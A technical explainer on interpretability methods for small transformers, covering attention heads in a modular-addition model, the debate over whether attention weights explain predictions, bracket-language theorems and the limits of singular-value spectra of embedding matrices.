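$$(\cos x - \cos y)(\sin x - \sin y) = \tfrac12 \sin 2x + \tfrac12 \sin 2y - \sin(x+y)$$

The second line contains $\sin(x+y)$, the sine of the summed angle, which the algorithm needs. The first line contains $\cos x\cos y$ but not $\sin x\sin y$, and the model needs both to build $\cos(x+y)$. Both lines also contain terms that depend on just one of the numbers, which don't help compute the sum. So each head contributes to the addition formula but leaves some of the computation to the MLP.

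The sigmoid is nearly straight. If it bent sharply, $A$ would also contain waves at three times the frequency, which would make the products much more complicated.

### Heads 1 and 3 cancel each other's patterns

Heads 1 and 3 both have frequency 42, and their coefficients have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. When head 1 puts a lot of weight on $a$, head 3 puts a lot on $b$. According to the fitted formula, their weights on $a$ add up to within about 0.02 of 1 on every input.

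Their OV circuits differ from those of heads 0 and 2. They copy all five key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues describe the two circuits as almost exactly the same. Suppose that they are exactly the same and call the shared map $M$, so that each head copies $Ma$ from the first number and $Mb$ from the second. If head 1 puts weight $A$ on $a$, head 3 puts $1 - A$ there, and their outputs are

$$\text{head 1:}\quad A\,Ma + (1-A)\,Mb$$

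$$\text{head 3:}\quad (1-A)\,Ma + A\,Mb$$

Both outputs go into the same residual stream, so the later layers receive only their sum:

$$\big(A + 1 - A\big)\,Ma + \big(1 - A + A\big)\,Mb = Ma + Mb$$

The sum is $Ma + Mb$ whether the attention pattern is a wave, a constant or random noise. Two heads that always split their attention evenly would each contribute $\tfrac12(Ma + Mb)$ and give the same total. The plot of average weights is therefore a better guide than the heatmap to what these two heads do together.

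All four heatmaps are equally regular, then, and fit the same formula about equally well, but they belong to heads with two different roles. Only the OV circuits tell the roles apart. Someone with a good eye might notice that the heatmaps of heads 1 and 3 are opposites and guess that they cancel, but this doesn't follow from the heatmaps. If head 3 copied $-M$ instead of $M$, the attention patterns would be exactly the same and the sum would be

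$$A\,Ma + (1-A)\,Mb - (1-A)\,Ma - A\,Mb = (2A - 1)(Ma - Mb)$$

The plain mean is now gone, leaving only the product. A pair of heads that only multiplied would have the same two heatmaps.

That hypothetical case also shows a weakness in the evidence. Nanda and colleagues' plot of the OV circuits shows how strongly each frequency appears in each head, but not in which direction of the residual stream, so $M$ and $-M$ would look identical. The claim that the circuits themselves are almost the same is their interpretation, and one could check it directly by subtracting one matrix from the other.

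Neuron activations later in the model indirectly support cancellation. If the patterns didn't cancel, the frequency-42 wave in the attention weights would multiply all five frequencies in the OV circuits and create mixed products such as $\cos(w_{42}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$. Nanda and Lieberum broke down the activations of all the neurons into products of waves and found that the only sizeable ones pair a frequency with itself. This fits cancellation well, although mixed products might also be present without the neurons responding to them.

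### What the cancelling heads are for

Everything the neurons receive about $a$ and $b$ comes through the heads, and heads 0 and 2 carry almost nothing but frequencies 35 and 52. Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore reach the neurons almost entirely through heads 1 and 3, whose attention patterns don't matter. Nanda and colleagues conclude that heads 1 and 3 amplify the key frequencies in the residual stream, which arguably understates their role.

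Removing all four heads raises the loss to 24.3, far above the 4.7 of a model that gives every answer equal probability. Without the heads, the model gives the same confident answer to every sum. However, loss alone is a poor guide to what information a component carries. Removing the connection that takes the equals sign's own vector past the heads raises the loss to 19.1, even though that vector holds no information about either number. Presumably the vector acts as a fixed offset that helps determine when the neurons switch on.

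It is unclear why training would produce two elaborate, opposite patterns whose effects cancel. The paper offers only a speculation, which is that weight decay keeps the embedding small and the model may compensate by using two of its heads to make the embedding's waves larger again. This would explain why some heads amplify, but not why their attention patterns are waves, since constant weights of one half would work just as well. Switching off weight decay is not a clean test of the idea, because without it or some other regularisation these networks memorise the training data and never generalise.

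### Products without attention

The neurons must be able to multiply waves by themselves, since no head forms products at frequencies 14, 41 or 42 once heads 1 and 3 cancel. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found a group of 44 neurons that work at frequency 14, and the products they need are there. Nanda and Lieberum were surprised by how well a ReLU does this. For two waves of the same frequency, with angles $x$ and $y$ again,

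$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos x + \cos y) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos x + 0.695\cos y + 0.43\cos x\cos y$$

The input on the left is just a sum, and a product appears on the right because the ReLU cuts off the negative values.

It is unclear how much the multiplication in heads 0 and 2 contributes. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof that a network can add modulo a number from an unweighted sum of its input tokens, so the model could in principle do without the multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that attention does the multiplying in trained models. It examines 703 networks that add modulo 59, some with learned attention and some with fixed attention or none, and finds that the first layer of neurons typically receives something close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no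 product.

Those networks have twice as many neurons and were trained on 90% of all pairs instead of 30%, so the result may not hold for the model that adds modulo 113. The two findings may also be compatible. Heads 1 and 3 send plain waves at all five frequencies, including 35 and 52, and these could outweigh the products from heads 0 and 2 at the neurons. Fixing the attention weights of heads 0 and 2 at one half would remove their products but keep their plain waves, and the change in loss would show how much the model depends on the products.

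## Different attention patterns behind the same behaviour

In the modular-addition model, heads 1 and 3 could have almost any attention patterns, as long as the two stayed opposite, and the model would still add correctly. Critics of attention heatmaps have turned cases like this into a general argument:

1. A heatmap identifies a model's algorithm only if a very different heatmap would mean a different algorithm.
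2. Models with very different heatmaps can behave in exactly the same way.
3. Models that behave in the same way run the same algorithm.

If all three premises hold, a heatmap can't identify the algorithm. Researchers have mostly argued about whether very different heatmaps go with the same behaviour, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Two models can reach the same answers by different methods, and their heatmaps may differ because of that. Even if many heatmaps go with one algorithm, each could still identify it, just as many photographs can identify the same person. Identification would fail if one photograph fit several people, so the critics also need cases where the same kind of heatmap appears in models that do different things.

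### Text classifiers

The dispute began with text classifiers built on recurrent networks rather than transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. If the largest weight in a film review falls on "waste", that does not by itself show that this word made the model call the review negative.

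If attention weights reflect how important each word is to a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the prediction's sensitivity to each word was only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between the weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30.

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights lead to different predictions, as they should if the weights explain the predictions. They shuffled the weights of each text among its words, and then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights were highest on "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive both times.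 They found such alternatives for a large share of the texts. The main exception was a model that detects diabetes in hospital records. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

Alternative attention patterns are especially easy to find for a yes-or-no question, because the output layer reduces each word's vector to a single number $z_t$. The prediction is then $\sigma(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t)$, ignoring any constant term. A recurrent network can spread the evidence from one word across the vectors of all the others. If every $z_t$ is near −4.6, the prediction is about 0.01 whatever the attention weights are. In simpler networks, where each vector depends only on its own word, the correlation with sensitivity rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

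In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest in text classifiers with five or ten categories. In their networks with attention over sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their category both when the highest weight was removed and when a random one was. They also removed weights one by one until the category changed, in descending order of either the weight itself or the prediction's sensitivity to it. In every model that mixed information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, the sensitivity order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the sensitivity order or better. Much of the difficulty in using attention to identify important words therefore comes from labelling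 a vector with one word when it holds information about many.

### What the reply saves

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had produced a model with the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

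They therefore trained whole networks, which they call adversaries, to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalises differences between the predictions of the adversary ($a$) and the ordinary model ($b$). The second, scaled by $\lambda$, rewards differences between their attention weights. The table gives each model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

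| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Adversary | Distance between adversary's and original weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

The adversaries are about as accurate as the originals, so single models with very different attention exist for these tasks. But the uniform column shows that some of the tasks barely need attention. On two sets of news texts, learned weights improved the score by less than 0.01 over uniform weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both sets. Changing a model's attention weights is a weak test if the model doesn't need them.

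They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on sentences but varied a great deal on records without diabetes, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

Their best evidence for attention comes from handing the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned for itself and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent model. With an adversary's weights, it fell to 0.700. (For this test they used adversaries with a larger $\lambda$ than those in the table, but the film-review adversary itself still scored 0.905.)

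The reply therefore shows that the learned weights carry information about which words matter for the task, but not that the model relies on those words. The film-review adversary was just as accurate with weights that were of little use to any other network. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. They think that attention can still offer a plausible explanation, but that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

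Later work disagreed about how demanding the adversary test is. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that it is too restrictive, because an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to copy its attention as well. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found adversaries for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Perhaps the last two tasks depend more on finding particular words.

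### Balanced brackets

None of these classifiers has a known algorithm to check a heatmap against. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the question in transformers, using a task with a textbook solution. They use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component at a time.

The task is to continue a string of brackets. A Dyck language consists of all strings in which brackets of $k$ types balance, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded Dyck language keeps only the strings whose depth never exceeds a limit $D$:

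$$\mathrm{Dyck}_{k,D} = \{\, w \in \mathrm{Dyck}_k : \max_i\, \mathrm{depth}(w_{1:i}) \le D \,\}$$

After "[()", the string may continue with a new opening bracket, but the only closing bracket allowed is "]". To predict it, the model must identify the type of the last unclosed bracket.

The textbook program keeps a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes it when its partner arrives, so the last unclosed bracket is always on top. Earlier studies had reported attention heads that seemed to do the same thing by attending at each position to the last unclosed bracket. After "[()", a head with this stack-like pattern would put its weight on the first position.

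### Why matched brackets have to cancel

Wen and colleagues' main theorem covers two-layer transformers with a simple first layer, whose output $e(x)$ for a bracket $x$ depends only on the bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, a closing bracket $y$ gives each bracket $x$ the score $s(y,x) = e(x)^T W_K^T W_Q\, e(y)$. The balance condition says that for every matching pair, an opening bracket $o$ and its partner $c$, and for any two closing brackets $y$ and $y'$,

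$$s(y,o) - s(y,c) = s(y',o) - s(y',c)$$

A closing bracket's attention score may be higher for one member of a pair than for the other, but the difference must be the same for every closing bracket. The ratio of the attention weights on the two members is then also the same for every closing bracket.

A model of this kind must meet the condition if it predicts as well as possible on strings of every length. The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a classic result about simple languages that works by repeating part of a string:

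1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Insert a matching pair, such as "()", $\beta$ times at a permitted place. The correct closing bracket at the end stays the same.
2. Each inserted pair adds the same vector $u$ to the head's output before normalisation. The total is $v + \beta u$, where $v$ comes from the original string.
3. LayerNorm rescales this total to length one. If $u$ is not zero, then as $\beta$ grows,

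$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\|v + \beta u\|} \to \frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

and the information in $v$ about which bracket is open disappears.

4. The model would then make the same prediction for strings that need different closing brackets. A model that is right at every length can't do this, so $u$ must be zero.
5. The vector $u$ is the sum of what the head copies from the two brackets, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. This sum can be zero for every attending bracket only if the two exponentials always have the same ratio, which is the balance condition.

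The proof assumes that what the head copies from a bracket is never zero by itself. Real training strings have limited length, so a companion theorem covers models that are nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. In these models, a matched pair may make a nonzero contribution, but its size relative to the signal from a short string of open brackets is at most a constant divided by $N$.

### Solving the task with uniform attention

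The condition ties the score of each closing bracket to that of its partner but leaves the partner's score free. The extreme case is a head with $W_Q = W_K = 0$. All its scores are zero, both sides of the equation are zero, and every position attends equally to everything before it. A model with such heads in both layers can still solve the task:

1. The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, which gives the depth divided by the number of tokens. The start token contributes 1 divided by the same number, so the model can recover the depth from the ratio.
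2. The second layer has a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. An opening bracket adds a vector in its direction and its partner subtracts it, so only the open brackets remain in the sum.
3. The MLP reads which type is open at the current depth.

After "[([]", for example, the sum is

$$b_{\text{square},1} + b_{\text{round},2} + b_{\text{square},3} - b_{\text{square},3} = b_{\text{square},1} + b_{\text{round},2}$$

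The depth is 2 and the open bracket at that depth is round, so the correct closing bracket is ")". Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

This uniform heatmap contains no trace of the brackets' structure, and the model that produces it counts and cancels brackets instead of running the stack algorithm. The case for one algorithm with many heatmaps comes from the other scores that the condition allows. If the scores of all the opening brackets change, the cancelling still works as long as their partners' scores follow and the copied vectors are adjusted to match, but the heatmap can look completely different.

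### Two models that share a weight matrix

Another theorem by Wen and colleagues concerns methods that examine a single weight matrix. For any target transformer with $L$ layers, a wider transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights between −1 and 1 can, with high probability, be pruned to compute almost the same function. Pruning here means only setting some weights to zero. This works because a large enough collection of random numbers almost always contains a subset that adds up to nearly any number needed. In the proof, two layers of the larger network imitate each layer of the target, and the remaining $2L$ layers pass their input on unchanged.

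The large network can be pruned to match either of two targets that do quite different things. The pass-through layers can go at any depth, so any given weight matrix can sit in one of them both times and be pruned in the same way. The two resulting networks then share that matrix exactly but compute different functions, so nobody could tell them apart from that matrix alone.

The theorem shows that reading one matrix isn't guaranteed to reveal a model's algorithm, but it has little bearing on trained models. Ordinary training adjusts weights rather than choosing which random ones to delete, and a layer that does nothing is an unlikely place to find an algorithm. Reading an embedding matrix has the same limitation, since a model that adds modulo 113 and one that subtracts could start from the same table of sines and cosines.

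### What training produces

To see whether ordinary training leads to stack-like attention, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on $\mathrm{Dyck}_{2,4}$ strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their second-layer heatmaps were not stack-like. The heatmaps also varied with the random starting weights and the way the model represents positions.

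The researchers measured the variation between two attention patterns $A$ and $B$ on the same input by adding up the squared differences of all their entries:

$$\mathrm{Variation}(A,B) = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

They averaged this over models from 40 random initialisations, on the input "]](((())))".

| Patterns compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard models with position encoding | 2.20 |
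| Standard models without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Models with the simple first layer | 0.24 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues conclude from the standard models that different starting points lead to very different heads. The comparison with random patterns supports this less strongly than it appears to, because random rows spread their weight over many positions, so any two are fairly similar. If two heads put all the weight of one row on different positions, that row alone adds 2 to the variation. An average of 2.20 could therefore come from heads that differ completely in about one row out of 16.

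Their additional experiments are more convincing. On strings of 19 brackets, with a slightly different architecture, the variation was between 5 and 9 in the second layer and about 24 to 26 in the third layer of three-layer models. Random patterns gave 3.33. Values around 25 are possible only if the heads concentrate their weight on different positions. First-layer heads had nearly uniform attention and differed very little.

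The 0.24 figure is a problem for the practical side of the argument. The theorem proves that attention patterns can vary widely in models with the simple first layer, but training these models from different starting weights produced nearly the same pattern. Wen and colleagues suspect that constraining the first layer leaves fewer solutions for training to find. Their heatmaps for these models still change with the learning rate and the choice of $e(x)$.

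Among models with the simple first layer, those that violated the balance condition more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. The researchers then penalised models for changing their predictions when a block of matched brackets came before the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. In a second set of experiments, on incomplete strings, the violations no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped. A heatmap shows only the head's attention scores, while the measure of violation also includes the vectors that the head copies.

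### Tidy patterns in copying models

Wen and colleagues also give an example of the converse, a neat heatmap that has nothing to do with the task. They trained transformers to copy strings of brackets. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the head seems to attend only to closing brackets. In a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attends to particular types of bracket, another attends to closing brackets, and a third never attends to one of the types.

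Copying brackets doesn't require matching them. The residual connection carries each token past the heads, so the model can give the right output whatever the heads attend to. Yet anyone who knew that these models were trained on balanced brackets could easily read the heatmaps as steps in matching them. In another four-layer model, one layer attends to closing brackets and another to the current position. The two patterns are equally tidy, but only attention to the current position fits the copying task.

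The heatmaps show that attention to closing brackets can appear in a model that doesn't need to match brackets. They don't prove on their own that these heads are idle, since a head might still help the model in a less obvious way.

### Models that do use a stack-like pattern

Wen and colleagues describe their theorems as results about which solutions exist, and they don't rule out readable patterns in trained models. They also say their results don't contradict work that traces the circuit of a particular model, and they cite the modular-addition analysis by Nanda and colleagues as one example.

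The theorem about balance also depends partly on where LayerNorm is placed. Wen and colleagues apply it to the head's output alone, whereas the standard GPT design adds the residual stream first. In the GPT design, a similar balance condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees a perfect solution for every length, because the head's contribution shrinks towards zero as the string grows. Trained models of both designs had similarly unreadable heatmaps.

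Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did find the stack-like pattern in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They also used two layers with one head each, but with at least 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of at least 10. In their 64-dimensional models, the second-layer head put at least 98% of its attention on the last open bracket, and this was stable across random starting weights. When they blocked attention from the closing bracket to that position, accuracy on their harder tasks for pairs at least 10 positions apart fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position.

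The number of bracket types may explain the different results, although neither paper tests this. The count-and-cancel solution needs a separate perpendicular direction for every combination of type and depth. For $\mathrm{Dyck}_{2,4}$ that is 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of 50 entries. For 20 types and 10 depths it is 200, too many for the 64-entry vectors of the largest models that Sharma and colleagues trained. A head that looks up the last open bracket doesn't have to distinguish all these combinations.

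In these models, the attention heatmap was a better guide than linear probing. A linear probe could recover the depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions it used hardly affected accuracy. However, the blocking experiment, rather than the heatmap, showed that the head's attention was necessary.

### Predicting what a model does on new inputs

Models with the same behaviour can run different algorithms, as is clear in a simpler bracket task. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. They left out of the training data every string like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model can therefore classify all its training strings correctly either by checking that the brackets are nested or just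 by counting them. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same task because the training data don't determine which algorithm a model learns.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings they were trained on. On the kinds left out of training, most fell into clearly separate groups, one following the nesting rule and another the counting rule. A few one-layer models used only the first bracket. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule.

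Li and colleagues then looked, on familiar strings, for heads whose attention separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, from positions where they don't. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The heatmaps therefore helped distinguish models that gave the same answers on all strings like their training data.

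However, the heads with this pattern don't necessarily carry out the nesting rule. When the researchers removed them, they found that some types suppress the rule. They also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, but removing the heads with that pattern didn't change the model's behaviour on those sentences.

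An attention pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of an algorithm without being part of its circuit. Li and colleagues needed hundreds of models whose rules they could test directly to establish that link, and someone with a single newly trained model has no such set for comparison.

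## What the singular values of an embedding matrix measure

Researchers also often start by plotting the singular values of the embedding matrix, which show how the token vectors are spread out in space. Unlike a heatmap, this plot depends only on the weights, so it requires no input.

### The singular value decomposition

Let $E$ be the embedding matrix with one row $e_a$ for each token $a$. In the modular-addition model, $E$ has 113 rows of 128 entries, leaving out the row for the equals sign. Each row is a point in 128-dimensional space. The first singular value comes from the direction along which the points lie furthest from the origin, measured by the sum of squares:

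$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_a (e_a \cdot v)^2$$

Call the best direction $v_1$. The second singular value comes from the best direction perpendicular to $v_1$, the third from the best direction perpendicular to both, and so on. Each $v_i$ has a partner $u_i$ with one entry per token, which is the token's coordinate along $v_i$ divided by $\sigma_i$. Together they rebuild the matrix:

$$E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

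The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of all the rows, so $\sigma_i^2$ is the part of that total along $v_i$.

Principal component analysis does the same thing after subtracting the average row $\mu$ from every row, a step known as centring. It measures spread around the average instead of distance from the origin. The directions $v_i$ are then the principal components, and $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the number of tokens is the variance along each one. For $n$ tokens, with $E_c$ for the centred matrix, the two versions are related by

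$$E^T E = E_c^T E_c + n\,\mu\mu^T$$

Without centring, the largest singular value is therefore at least $\sqrt{n}\,\|\mu\|$, even if the tokens differ very little from one another.

### An embedding made of circles

Suppose an embedding consists of $K$ perfect circles, one for each of $K$ different frequencies. Each circle has two directions $p_k$ and $q_k$ of length $A$ (a radius here, not an attention weight), and all $2K$ directions are perpendicular to one another:

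$$e_a = \sum_{k} \big(\cos(w_k a)\, p_k + \sin(w_k a)\, q_k\big)$$

The coordinates of the 113 numbers along $p_k$ are $A\cos(w_k a)$. A squared cosine averages one half over full turns, so the squares of these coordinates add up to $A^2 \times 113/2 = 56.5A^2$. The sines give the same total. The cosine and sine lists are also all perpendicular to each other, so these coordinates already give the singular value decomposition. $2K$ of the singular values equal $A\sqrt{56.5} \approx 7.5A$, and the rest are zero.

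Centring makes no difference here because every wave averages to zero. It would matter if training also added the same vector of length $A$, perpendicular to all the circles, to every row. The uncentred spectrum would then gain a singular value of $A\sqrt{113} \approx 10.6A$, larger than any of the circles', even though the added vector doesn't distinguish between numbers.

### Several measures with one name

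Researchers often reduce a spectrum to one number that estimates how many directions the matrix effectively uses. Let $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be direction $i$'s share of the sum of squared singular values. The fraction of variance explained by the top $k$ directions is $p_1 + \dots + p_k$, though this is strictly a fraction of variance only if the matrix has been centred. The table applies the usual summaries to three embeddings: five equal circles, the same five with one circle twice as large, and five equal circles plus noise that makes each of the other 103 singular values a tenth as large as the circles'.

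| Summary | Formula | Five equal circles | One circle doubled | Weak noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for 90% of variance | smallest $k$ with $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9$ | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1$ | 10 | 4 | 11.0 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4 = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 10 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Entropy-based rank | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$ | 10 | 8 | 17.0 |
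| Entropy-based rank, without squaring | the same with $\sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ for $p_i$ | 10 | 9.5 | 65.3 |
| Exact rank | number of nonzero $\sigma_i$ | 10 | 10 | 113 |

Papers use "effective rank" for almost any row of this table. *ER-LoRA* (2025) uses it for the entropy-based rank and the stable rank, *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio, and *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses it mainly for the number of directions needed for a set share of the total. Many papers report an effective rank without giving a formula, and in the last example the value could be anywhere from 10 to 65 depending on the formula.

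The summaries agree only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy-based rank computed from the same shares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that entropy gives more weight to a long tail of small values. This makes the entropy-based rank a poor choice for counting circles in a noisy embedding. With the stable rank, one large circle can hide the others.

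None of these numbers measures how many circles the model uses. If the addition model's embedding consisted only of equal circles, one for each of the six frequencies that stand out in it, the stable rank, the participation ratio and both entropy-based ranks would all be 12. But the model mainly uses five of those frequencies.

### What the spectrum leaves out

Reordering the rows of $E$ doesn't change its singular values, because the sum over tokens that defines them has no order. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change them either, because the best directions rotate with the points. Four tokens in two dimensions are enough to show what this hides:

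| Token | Circle in order | Circle scrambled | Triangle and its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.58) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.58) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1.15) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Singular values | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41, 1.41 |

In the ordered circle, adding 1 is always a quarter turn, so a model can add numbers by adding their angles. In the scrambled circle, going from 0 to 1 is a half turn and from 1 to 2 is a quarter turn backwards, so adding angles gives wrong answers. For multiplication, though, a scrambled order can be the right one. The last column isn't a circle. All three tables have an average row of zero, so centring doesn't distinguish them.

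A pair of equal singular values is therefore consistent with a circle but is weak evidence for one, because the order of the tokens is in the vectors $u_i$, which a plot of singular values leaves out. A real direction may also be too weak to stand out in the spectrum, as Seddik (2026) proves in *How Does Attention Help?* for a simple embedding table with two classes of token.

Singular values don't change under rotation, which makes them useful for comparing models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared independently trained copies of a two-layer bracket model and of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation. A researcher can compare the singular values of two such copies directly, but comparing their embedding matrices entry by entry would be meaningless.

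### Changes that alter the spectrum but not the model

Some changes to the weights alter singular values without affecting any output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more generally that if a quantity changes when the model's function doesn't, it is a property of how the weights are written down, not of the model. Here are three such changes, using matrices with two columns.

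| Change | Matrix examined | Singular values before | Singular values after | Unchanged product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch the residual stream | $E$, the ordered circle above | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83, 0.71 | $E$ times the next matrix |
| Move scale into LayerNorm | $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.25 | $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ |
| Trade scale between query and key | $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ | 1, 1 | 10, 1 | $W_Q^T W_K$ |

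Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. If both matrices are the identity, replacing $W_Q$ with $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $W_K$ with $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$ leaves every score the same, but $W_Q$ now looks as though one direction dominates. More generally, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(\Lambda^{-1})^T W_K$ leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$. The value and output matrices can also be changed in this way without affecting their product. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding position restrict which changes are possible.

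After rescaling a vector, LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_j$. If $\gamma_1$ is multiplied by 4, dividing the first column of the next matrix, $W$, by 4 cancels the change. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. If a model's layers and unembedding receive the residual stream only through LayerNorm, adding 0.1 to all 128 entries of every embedding row does not change the output. But a $113 \times 128$ matrix filled with 0.1 has a singular value of about 12, which could easily be the largest in the plot.

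The addition model has no LayerNorm, which makes its embedding spectrum less meaningful. We can stretch the model's residual stream along any direction without changing its answers, as long as every matrix that writes to the stream applies the stretch and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. In the table, $E$ becomes $E\,\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and the next matrix absorbs $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$. The circle becomes an ellipse, and its two singular values, which were equal, now differ by a factor of four.

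Trained models may not stray far in this way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured the sizes of paired attention matrices in eight public models, and balancing each pair took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Weight decay also pushes towards balance, because it favours the equivalent version of a model with the smallest total squared weights. The spectrum of the addition model's embedding is therefore not arbitrary, but its exact shape depends on the training method as well as the algorithm.

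Small differences in how the weights are written down can greatly change some measurements. Kim rescaled the heads of a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then removed from each version the 22 heads that a common gradient-based score ranked lowest. The removed heads were mostly the same, with four differences, but one version had 95% accuracy afterward and the other had 51%, about the same as guessing.

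### Which products are safe to analyse

The safest matrices to decompose start and end at tokens, because every change of basis in between cancels out. In the notation used for the addition model, where $W_E = E^T$, two such products are

$$W_E^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

An attention head's query-key (QK) circuit matrix contains the attention score from each token to each other token, before position vectors are added. Its output-value (OV) circuit matrix contains the direct effect of each token on each logit through that head.

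Whether the spectra of shorter products are safe to analyse depends on normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a form of LayerNorm that rescales vectors without subtracting the average. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating every matrix that touches the residual stream then leaves the function unchanged, but stretching the stream along one direction generally changes it. Once the learned weights $\gamma$ are multiplied into the matrices that follow them, the spectra of $W_Q^T W_K$, $W_O W_V$ and $E$ are therefore safe to analyse, apart from an overall scale for the last two. In a model without normalisation, stretching the stream changes all three spectra, and only the number of nonzero singular values is sure to stay the same. The spectrum of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by itself is never safe to analyse, with or without normalisation.

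Products that end at ReLU neurons are only partly independent of how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 3 and dividing its output weights by 3 doesn't change what the model computes. The ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found between the neurons and the logits would remain after such a change, but their relative strengths might differ.

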